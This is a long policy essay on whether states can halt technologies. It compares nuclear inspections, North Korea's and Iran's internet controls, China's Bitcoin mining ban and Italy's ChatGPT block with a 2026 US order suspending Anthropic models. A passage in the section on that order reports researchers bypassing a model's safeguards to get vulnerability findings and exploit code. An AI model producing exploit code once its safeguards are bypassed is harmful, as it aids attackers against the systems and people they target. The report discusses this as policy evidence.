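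1. Before any visit, each country gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, with an identifying number for every missile, and reported changes.
2. The inspecting country announced its visit at least 32 hours before its team arrived, and named the base only after the team had landed.
3. The host stopped moving missiles at the base and told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile there carried.
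4. The inspectors chose a missile. The host opened its nose, with covers over the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes.
5. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

A few such visits can deter cheating. Suppose one missile in ten carries more warheads than its owner has declared, and inspectors pick ten missiles at random each year. The chance that they miss every false declaration is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%, so they have a 65% chance of finding at least one. Over two years, that chance rises to 88%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the calculation shows why inspectors did not have to check every missile.

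The United States and Russia made 328 inspections under New START. Both could accept the inspections partly because covers over the warheads let inspectors count them without learning how to build one. Each country also had the same inspection rights, and satellites could already see the missile silos. But New START did not count warheads in storage, which would have been much harder to find than deployed ones.

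The pandemic stopped the inspections in March 2020. After invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, and in 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. New START expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. SIPRI (2026) says the whole framework for controlling strategic nuclear arms has collapsed. Distrustful rivals accepted intrusive checks for about thirty years, with one short gap between treaties, but the checks did not survive a severe breakdown in relations.

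### How far does the nuclear comparison hold for AI?

Maas's Verfassungsblog essay names three features of technologies that helped governments hold back on their own. Some technologies took many years to build, with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable to sell along the way. Some belonged largely to one institution, which could stop. Some were unpopular with the public. Maas found these features missing or weaker in AI, and added that AI also lacks many of the features that made joint weapons bans possible.

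The first of these differences is larger now than when Maas wrote in 2022. AI companies sell each generation of models while they develop the next, so they have customers and income that a bomb project never had. Several companies in at least two rival countries make leading models, so no single institution can stop the work. Public dislike is probably the easiest of the three to change. An accident can turn opinion quickly, as Three Mile Island did, although it did not make Americans shut down their existing reactors.

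Much of the recent debate concerns verification. Many of the works that Hatz reviews point out that software is hard to monitor, develops quickly and is largely in private hands. But in a 2023 study of the successes and failures of nuclear inspections, Mauricio Baker argued that checks on AI could become about as manageable as those on nuclear weapons. Inspectors would have to concentrate on physical things such as chips, and governments would have to develop the methods in advance. Most proposals for AI treaties take this approach.

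Chips are an imperfect substitute for uranium as something to control. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 work on controlling compute Hatz also reviews, note that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that nuclear technology has no equivalent to releasing a model's weights. A state that gives away enriched uranium no longer has it, but published weights can be copied without limit. Counting chips also reveals less than counting warheads, because chips have many permitted uses. Hickey, also covered in Hatz's review, draws a similar lesson from the treaty on medium-range missiles and argues that governments should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart.

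Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because the comparison supplies concepts, warns of mistakes and makes ambitious proposals seem less strange. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not make a halt to AI more feasible. That depends on whether the conditions that helped nuclear control also exist for AI.

One of those conditions was political. Boudreaux and colleagues, also covered in Hatz's review, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from everyone else. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. If the powers did, the nuclear precedent suggests they would restrict other countries' access to the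 most capable models and keep their own.

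## Can a modern state keep a digital technology from its people?

Most people use digital technology over a network, on machines that somebody else owns. A government can try to stop them by cutting off the network, as North Korea and Iran have done, by shutting down the machines, as China has tried to do, or by giving orders to the company that runs them, as Italy did. These cases, which also involve software, are closer to AI than gun laws or missile treaties are, because software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily.

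### North Korea's missing internet

North Korea has never let its general public onto the global internet. People in other countries began to go online in large numbers in the mid-1990s, so the restriction has lasted about thirty years. It took shape under Kim Jong Il, who died in 2011, and his son Kim Jong Un has tightened it. The restriction therefore meets both conditions for a durable halt and is the strongest digital example. However, as in Tokugawa Japan, power has only passed within one family.

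Estimates of how many people in North Korea can use the global internet vary widely. Pscore, a South Korean human rights group, interviewed 24 North Korean defectors and surveyed another 158. Digital Watch's *New research reveals realities of going online in North Korea* reports that, by their accounts, a handful of families with ties to Kim and some foreigners have full access, and a few thousand privileged people have limited access. DataReportal's *Digital 2024* estimated that fewer than 10,000 people could open foreign websites, while its *Digital 2026* says fewer than 100,000. Outsiders cannot count the users, so the difference probably does not mean that their number grew tenfold in two years. Even 100,000 people would be less than 0.4% of the population.

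Everyone else is limited to Kwangmyong, a sealed national intranet that carries only what the government approves. An Associated Press story in the South China Morning Post describes doctors using it for video consultations and privileged citizens using it to shop and bank by card. The state gets some of the economic benefit of networking without letting people read foreign news. This is close to Acemoglu's middle option between blocking a technology and allowing it freely.

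North Korea's rulers use the real internet themselves and profit from it. Xataka On's *North Korea Lost Internet Access This Weekend* lists government hackers, military officers, state agencies and scientists among those with much broader access. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The government reserves the internet for its own use and has given no sign that it could renounce a technology that earns it so much.

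North Korea can keep its public off the internet fairly easily. According to Xataka On, the country connects to the outside world through two fibre-optic links, one to China and one to Russia. Foreign films, songs and news are much harder to keep out, because people can carry them across the border as files. A 2020 law punishes people who watch South Korean programmes with up to 15 years of hard labour, and people who distribute them in quantity with death. The state also runs special inspection squads and has put up hundreds of kilometres of new fencing along the Chinese border since 2020, officially because of the pandemic. German security researchers who examined a North Korean tablet in 2016 found that it took screenshots that its owner could not delete. Nobody outside the country has a reliable figure for what all this costs.

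Foreign videos get into North Korea even though the ban on them carries the death penalty. South Korea's unification ministry interviewed 6,351 defectors between 2013 and 2022, and more than 80% of those who had left in 2016–2020 said they had watched foreign videos at home. The true national figure is probably lower, because most defectors come from provinces near the Chinese border, and people who watch foreign television may be more inclined to leave. Some North Koreans have also reached the internet through China. OpenNet Initiative's *North Korea*, an early survey, describes a growing black market in smuggled Chinese phones that could connect to Chinese networks.

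The government seems to regard the leaks as a serious threat, since it keeps adding controls. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: North Korea* cites a United Nations report that found greater restrictions on access to information.

North Korea has therefore been much better at keeping out live connections than files. An AI model's weights are also a file, and just as portable. A smuggled model would still be less useful than a smuggled film, because a film plays on a cheap device, while a leading model needs several expensive chips and a steady supply of electricity. North Koreans would struggle to find either.

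### Iran's shutdowns

Iran's government has cut off people who already depend on the internet. Many of the country's about 90 million people sell goods through Instagram and Telegram because they can't afford to rent a shop.

Iran's government has repeatedly cut access to the international internet, usually during unrest or war. New Lines Magazine reports cuts during the 2022 protests, for several weeks around the 12-day war of June 2025, and for about seven days during new protests in January 2026. The several weeks in 2025 must include partial restrictions, since the near-total blackout lasted only a few days.

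Iran's internet shutdown began at about midday on 28 February 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked the country. It lasted 88 days, or 2,093 hours by the monitoring group NetBlocks' count, and Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout* (2026) calls it the longest in modern history. Traffic stayed below 1% of its earlier level, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026).

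Officials said the shutdown would prevent cyberattacks, espionage and wartime surveillance (Latin Times, 2026). But ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) points out that the restrictions had begun months earlier, in response to protests over the economy. *The price of access* (Payande, 2026) describes a 40-day military confrontation, so the blackout also continued for almost seven weeks after the main fighting. The government was therefore probably at least as afraid of its own people as of foreign hackers.

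#### Who paid and who stayed online

Estimates of the economic damage differ by a factor of six.

| Source | Loss per day | Over 88 days |
|---|---|---|
| NetBlocks, in Independent Persian | $37.35 million | $3.3 billion |
| Official figures cited by an Iranian economist, in DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) and other DW coverage | $37.7 million | $3.3 billion |
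| Babel's *Iran begins restoring internet access after record 2093-hour blackout* | over $6 million | over $0.5 billion |

NetBlocks' total of $3.3 billion is its daily estimate multiplied by 88, so it would miss any damage that grew as the shutdown continued. The total is roughly 1% of what Iran produces in a year, but some people suffered much heavier losses. The economist Hassan Mansur told DW that online businesses had lost between 50% and 90% of their revenue and that some had disappeared. Babel reports that up to five million jobs depend on the internet. A programmer interviewed by Reuters said that many people who sold through Instagram and Telegram "lost everything during this blackout" (Al-Monitor (2026)).

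The rulers did not share equally in these losses. Payande writes that access became tiered, with some people staying connected and others paying for it. Iranians call the exempted phone lines "white SIM cards". Such exemptions make a shutdown easier to sustain, since the people who could end it are still online. They also create resentment. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) quotes a user who asked why some agencies kept privileged access if cutting the internet was a security necessity for everyone. Some posts making this complaint looked coordinated, but Digital Impact Lab had also found 46 references to the exempted lines in the previous month's sample.

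#### Why service came back

The first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, announced the reopening on 26 May and said President Masoud Pezeshkian had asked for it. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) notes that negotiators then seemed close to a more permanent truce. The communications minister admitted that the restrictions had seriously harmed online business. Economic pressure coincided with the approaching truce, so it is hard to know which mattered more. Economic losses alone did not force a quick decision, because the government had tolerated them for almost three months. The January cut ended after about a week, before losses could have grown very large, which suggests the government uses shutdowns mainly to get through emergencies.

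Service returned only in part. OPB reports that devices' ability to connect had recovered to about 86% of its earlier level, but traffic to only about 40%. A week later ACLED described very slow connections, blocked apps, and workaround tools that no longer worked or were unaffordable. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) suggests that Iran may be moving to a hybrid model, with some access restored under much tighter control. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates internet freedom, lowered Iran's score from 13 to 9 out of 100, level with China and Myanmar, according to Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس* (2026). Iran's rulers may have found selective access easier to maintain than a blackout.

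Some people stayed in touch with the outside world through expensive workaround tools and smuggled satellite equipment. The satellite links worry officials most. Iran can impose a shutdown by giving orders to a few companies because international traffic passes through state-controlled gateways, which satellite traffic bypasses. In September 2026 a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if satellite internet became widespread, the state would have to cut off the electricity in a crisis instead. Digital Impact Lab thinks he was mainly trying to discourage people from buying the equipment, since a power cut would also stop hospitals, banks and the state's own offices. Even so, he in effect admitted that the government's control depends on people using its cables.

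### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's campaign against Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for policing computing power. Miners use specialised computers to compete at solving numerical puzzles, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoins. A large mining site looks much like a data centre, with thousands of machines, loud fans and a large electricity supply.

In May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet promised to crack down on cryptocurrency mining, citing financial risk. Officials also wanted to save electricity and meet climate targets. Provincial governments ordered sites to close over the following weeks, and in September the central government banned new mining projects and all cryptocurrency transactions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated where the world's mining took place.

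| Date | China's share of world Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | about 75% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |
| October 2025 | about 14% |

The last figure comes from Hashrate Index, an industry data service that uses a different method, so the fall from 21% to 14% may not be exact. Even at 14%, China was the world's third-largest mining country four years after the ban.

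Bitcoin mines in China did shut down in the summer of 2021. The computing power of the whole Bitcoin network, which anyone can estimate from its public records, fell by about half between May and early July, roughly what one would expect if nearly every machine in China had stopped. Many owners shipped their machines abroad, mainly to the United States and Kazakhstan, and the network had recovered by the end of the year. China had pushed out much of the industry, but worldwide mining was reduced for no more than about six months.

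The figure of zero for July and August is less reliable. The Cambridge researchers relied on location data from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, and miners can disguise where they are. The researchers thought it unlikely that a fifth of the world's mining had been rebuilt in China within a month. They suspected that some miners had continued secretly and became visible in the data again when they grew less worried. A government using the same data would have concluded in August that its ban had succeeded completely.

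Bitcoin mining in China has also grown, even though the country's share of the network fell from 46% in April 2021 to 14% in October 2025. The whole network became more than six times as powerful over that period, so by a rough calculation, China's computing power about doubled. Newer machines are far more efficient, so Chinese miners probably used less electricity in 2025 than the legal industry had before the ban. If inspectors look for heavy electricity use, their work gets harder every year as hardware improves.

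Even so, 14% of the world's mining uses perhaps two to three gigawatts, roughly the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. State companies run China's grid and could presumably find most of a load that size if they wanted to. Reuters reported in November 2025 that miners were drawn by cheap electricity and by data centres that local governments had overbuilt. Xinjiang produces more electricity than it can easily send elsewhere. A local government that sells surplus power to a miner earns money, while the benefits of the ban go to Beijing.

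Some local officials helped miners. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for taking bribes and abusing his power. He had supported a company whose mining machines used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and officials had disguised the consumption in their statistics. Xiao had done most of this before the national ban, but the same incentives remained afterwards. The recovery of Chinese mining is therefore evidence of both official tolerance and successful hiding, and nobody has determined how much each contributed.

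AI chips would be harder to police than Bitcoin mining machines. The standard mining machine can do nothing else useful, so an inspector who finds one running has found a breach. An inspector who finds a GPU would still have to learn what it was computing. Secret AI use would also leave nothing like Bitcoin's public record, from which outsiders could tell that mining had recovered. Training is easier to police than mining in one respect, because the chips that train a leading model have to be linked, while mining machines can work separately in small groups. Inference is more like mining in this respect.

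### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models. OpenAI itself withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, without the Garante cutting off access, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023). In June 2026 the United States government forced Anthropic to do much the same with two models.

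In a notice of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante set conditions for ChatGPT's return, giving OpenAI until the end of the month to improve transparency and users' rights and to settle the legal basis for training. ChatGPT came back on 28 April after OpenAI provided more information and more rights for users, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). The block lasted four weeks, and the regulator had always meant it to be temporary.

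#### What happened to programmers

Because the block began suddenly and only in Italy, economists could use it to measure how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on four working days before the block and four after it. If the Italian users' behavior changed more than the others', the block was the likely reason.

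The study found no significant effect on overall output. On an average day, about 23% of users did some productive work on the site. The block raised this share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (standard error 0.8), which could easily have been chance. It did reduce one routine task, closing "issues" such as reported bugs. The share of users who did this fell by 0.45 percentage points, about a third of the 1.4% average.

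Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to do productive work in the first two working days after the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty answers had been slowing beginners down, or that the chatbot had been distracting them, but they cannot tell which from their data.

An earlier version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a much larger effect, with Italian output falling by around 50% for two working days. That figure covered only releases, the finished versions of software that programmers publish, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The other measures of activity showed no significant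 change. The 2024 version uses more than four times as many programmers and replaces the earlier one, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to how much a halt to AI would reduce output.

But four days may be too short to show the effects of losing a tool. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it ended. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the learning of new programming languages by 8.4%. It also found that beginners gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with Kreitmeir and Raschky's result. The longer study is probably better evidence on the effects of a lasting halt. But both studies cover a chatbot that had been public for only four months, and other AI coding tools, such as GitHub Copilot, stayed available.

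Italians also quickly looked for ways around the block. On the first working day after it began, searches for tools that disguise a user's location were 52 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate they would have been without it. The increase faded over the next three days, they think because people had found what they needed. Use of one such tool was about 9% higher over the week. These figures do not measure how many people regained access to ChatGPT, and many employers forbid such tools on office computers.

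#### What regulators have done since

Italy has found it harder to act against companies that do not cooperate. In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek for information about its chatbot. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had already removed its app from the Italian app stores, but the order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), recorded that the website still worked for registered users.

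Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, explains why DeepSeek stayed available in Italy. Italian law lets the authorities make internet providers block pirated football and illegal betting, but it gave the Garante no such power over privacy breaches. The Garante wrote to an association of providers, which was willing to talk but blocked nothing. Parliament could close this legal gap.

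The Garante has kept issuing orders. In October 2025 it acted against ClothOff, a service based in the British Virgin Islands that makes fake nude pictures from photographs (Liguori and Ciapparelli, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*, 2025). It has had to share authority over larger companies. In January 2026 it warned users and providers of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok about fake images, working with the Irish regulator that leads on Musk's company X (Reuters, *Italy’s privacy watchdog warns Grok over deepfake AI content*, 2026).

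The Garante's case against OpenAI also failed. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the €15 million fine the Garante had imposed in 2024. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction. OpenAI had set up a European base in Ireland while the case was under way, so the Irish regulator should have taken it over. Whether OpenAI broke the law remains undecided.

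### Cost, dependence and equipment

Of the four measures, only North Korea's is durable. The Chinese ban is five years old, and the other two ended within three months.

| | North Korea: internet | Iran: internet, 2026 | China: Bitcoin mining | Italy: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the rulers | low | moderate, since favoured users stayed online | low | low |
| Dependence when it began | almost none | very high | low, except among miners and some local governments | low |
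| Equipment within the state's reach | two international links | a few gateways | large, power-hungry sites | none that mattered |
| What got through | foreign media in quantity | under 1% of traffic | about 14% of world mining in 2025 | unknown, though many people looked for workarounds |

North Korea had every advantage in this comparison, so we cannot tell from its case which one mattered most. Its timing is probably the hardest to copy. The government blocked access to the internet before its people had built businesses, friendships or habits online, so it never had to take anything away. A government that banned AI now would be in a position more like Iran's.

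Iran shows that high dependence does not prevent a shutdown. Its rulers imposed heavy losses on millions of people for 88 days and were still in power at the end. Dependence seems to have changed the form of the restrictions, because the government exempted people it needed and later restored limited service. The harm to the rulers themselves may therefore predict how long a halt lasts better than the harm to the country does. If officials need the technology as much as the public does, they will want exemptions too, and each exemption moves the halt closer to reserved use.

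China's experience suggests that a state can shut large, visible sites within weeks but will struggle to keep small ones closed when local officials profit from them. Italy had no sites to shut, because ChatGPT ran on computers abroad and its Italian users needed only an ordinary phone or laptop. The block on ChatGPT worked as well as it did because OpenAI wanted to do business in Europe. The order against DeepSeek worked poorly because DeepSeek apparently cared less about that. Most countries are in Italy's position, since companies run the leading models mainly from the United States and China. Such a country can ask the company to withdraw, or it can interfere with the network.

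Interfering with the network may also reduce AI use by less than it reduces total traffic. EconoTimes reports that during Iran's blackout, Bitcoin activity in the country rose from about 20% of its normal level at the start to more than 75% by the end, when total internet traffic was still below 1%. Exempted users may account for much of that activity, and the data cannot show whether ordinary households could reach their money. But Bitcoin payments and typed chatbot questions both use very little data, so people could still use AI over the few remaining connections even if a country lost almost all of its video, shopping and social media.

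## Who could stop AI deployment today?

Italy had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation because the computers that ran ChatGPT were abroad. The governments and companies that control those computers are in a much stronger position. Almost all AI use depends on a few firms, in a few countries, that make the chips, run the data centres and hold the leading models.

A refusal by an AI laboratory would take effect much faster than one by the chip factories. If a laboratory switched off its service, its users would lose it the same day, as happened in June 2026, when the United States government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks. If the chip factories closed, existing chips would keep running, so the closure would mainly slow growth.

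### From lithography machines to chatbots

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits too fine for older equipment. Factories use these machines to make processors, usually designed by another company. The processors need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to avoid leaving them idle. The finished chips go into data centres, where the laboratories run their models. Many of these data centres are run by cloud companies that rent out computing power.

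| | Largest firms | Countries | What a refusal would stop | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands | new factory capacity | a year or more |
| Advanced chip factories | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan | nearly all new AI chips | weeks to months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, over half; Samsung and Micron, nearly all the rest | South Korea, about 80%; United States | nearly all new AI chips | weeks to months |
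| AI chip design | Nvidia, over half of AI computing power; Google and Amazon, much of the rest | United States | most sales of new chips | days |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, about 60% of cloud services | United States, about 75% of AI computing power; China, about 15% | use of any model running there | hours |
| Leading closed models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | United States | use of those models | hours |

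Most of the percentages are industry estimates for 2025. The national shares of computing power are rough, because they come from a survey of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues that covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold, because so few factories make them.

Companies that make chipmaking machines, memory and chips lose most of their control when they deliver the goods. ASML keeps a little more than the others because its customers need its engineers and spare parts. If deliveries of new AI chips stopped tomorrow and owners retired a sixth of their remaining chips each year, about 48% of today's computing power would still be running after four years. The retirement rate is invented, but at any plausible rate people would go on using AI for years.

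Cloud companies and laboratories can act much faster because they run the computers. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that models from competing firms may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. One large cloud company could therefore interrupt several rival services at once by refusing to host them, although a laboratory with contracts elsewhere could move some of its work.

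The United States government has some power over nearly every part of this chain. Most of the chip designers, cloud companies and leading laboratories are American, and American export law covers many advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could each delay the supply of new chips, but none could switch off the services already running in American data centres.

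### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

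On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied worldwide, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

The US government's order to suspend access to the model Fable arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. That evening, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. His log, published in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026), shows that Fable last answered just before 9:58 p.m. and was gone a minute later. The government therefore took about four hours and 40 minutes to remove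 a model that Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The removal may have been late, since Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the error message Willison received recommended one of them. Users lost the best model but could still use AI much as they had the week before. The episode is therefore good evidence of how quickly a company can withdraw a closed model, but much weaker evidence of how the public would react to losing AI altogether.

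### Was the order legal?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

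The letter cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia might obtain an item. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. An export control expert said the department had never used the 2018 power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

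There are good reasons to doubt that these powers extend that far. Anthropic's users receive answers over the internet, not the model itself. The department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, while the order applied to Canadians and Germans as well as Russians.

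An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had met the 2018 act's requirements for consultation and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that no review by other agencies had been necessary.

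The legal doubts made little practical difference in June. Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, so the government did not first have to persuade a judge. Imposing the halt took only a cabinet secretary, some officials and a company that would not risk prosecution. A longer halt would give courts and Congress more time to intervene.

### How the models came back

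Anthropic and the government negotiated almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic tested the Amazon technique on other models and reported that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the code that exploited the flaw. If these results are right, the order blocked only capabilities that a determined hacker could get elsewhere.

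The government first restored access for a list of approved organisations. On June 26 Lutnick allowed these organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and Anthropic said they included operators of critical infrastructure. The public version stayed switched off for the next few days. This reserved use suited the government, which wanted the model used to defend computer systems.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. The company said the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were back the next day. His letter said Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious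 activity.

Fable's quick return is discouraging for anyone who wants a durable halt. Anthropic had kept everything it needed to run Fable and restored it within a day of getting permission. A chip factory that had shut down and lost its workers would take far longer to restart.

### What power did the government keep?

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that the letter contained no criteria for doing so and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

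Other companies had probably drawn that conclusion already. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government, saying the government had requested the limited release. The administration approved a general release about twelve days later. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order stated explicitly that it did not create a licensing requirement.

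Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) and makes the argument more fully in the earlier *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). In Conner's view, no single step created this system, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its best model will find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. By October the government still had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had seen it.

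The argument is partly persuasive, because within one month two of the three leading laboratories needed the government's agreement to offer their newest models to everyone. But both models reached the public within weeks, so the government has used this power only to delay and shape releases so far.

The government could also use the power selectively. It had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Conner warns that a president could secretly approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's. This would let a ruler reward friends and punish critics without giving up any AI.

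### Chinese companies and rented chips

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that it says is meant to stop firms from getting around the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

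The rule works by attaching a condition to the chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

1. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies.
2. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China.
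3. Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly a chip's top speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Data centres that pool their work count as one.
4. Data centres that already supply this much have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Barnett's lower figure for training a frontier model is 10,000 chips, about thirteen times as many. But a single eight-chip machine can run such a model, and 760 chips would fill 95 of these machines. A Chinese company could apparently rent slightly less than the limit in each of several unconnected data centres. That would be awkward for training, which needs closely linked chips, but good enough for answering users' questions. The rule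 is therefore likely to hinder building new Chinese models more than using existing ones.

Enforcement will depend on data centres knowing their customers and telling the truth about them. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (AP, via ABC News, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The new rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American-owned buyers. President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid damaging relations with China, so a government may hesitate to use a control it already has.

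The same rule that added a detailed control on rented chips also removed the previous administration's export category for model weights, which this administration had never enforced. Officials who want to stop a particular model may have to rely on letters like the one sent to Anthropic.

### When a laboratory limits its own model

Laboratories also restrict models without being ordered to. Before June, Anthropic warned about the hacking abilities of an earlier Mythos model and kept it from wide release. It then gave Mythos 5 only to partners it had vetted, which is an example of reserved use by a private firm.

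A company that runs its model on its own servers can also block individual uses. Fable's classifiers block requests that look like attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably innocent. This is a little like Tokugawa gun control, except that a classifier can check every request, while the shogunate could not inspect every gun.

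The inspection is imperfect, however. Anthropic says that probably no company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. Anthropic's restraint also does not bind other companies. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) advises assuming that other frontier models are no more than a few months behind. One laboratory's refusal therefore delays deployment by roughly that long, unless its competitors refuse too.

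### What lies outside American control

China has its own supply chain. Huawei designs AI chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them with older lithography machines, Chinese cloud companies run them, and laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI train models on chips of various origins. The chain is weaker than the American one, especially in chipmaking and memory, but it works. Neither the American nor the Chinese government could shut down AI services running in the other country's data centres by issuing an order.

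Inside China, the government could probably act at least as fast as Lutnick did. Since 2023, companies have had to register most public chatbots with the authorities, who can also give orders to cloud companies. As with Bitcoin mining, large, visible sites would be easier to close than small or hidden ones.

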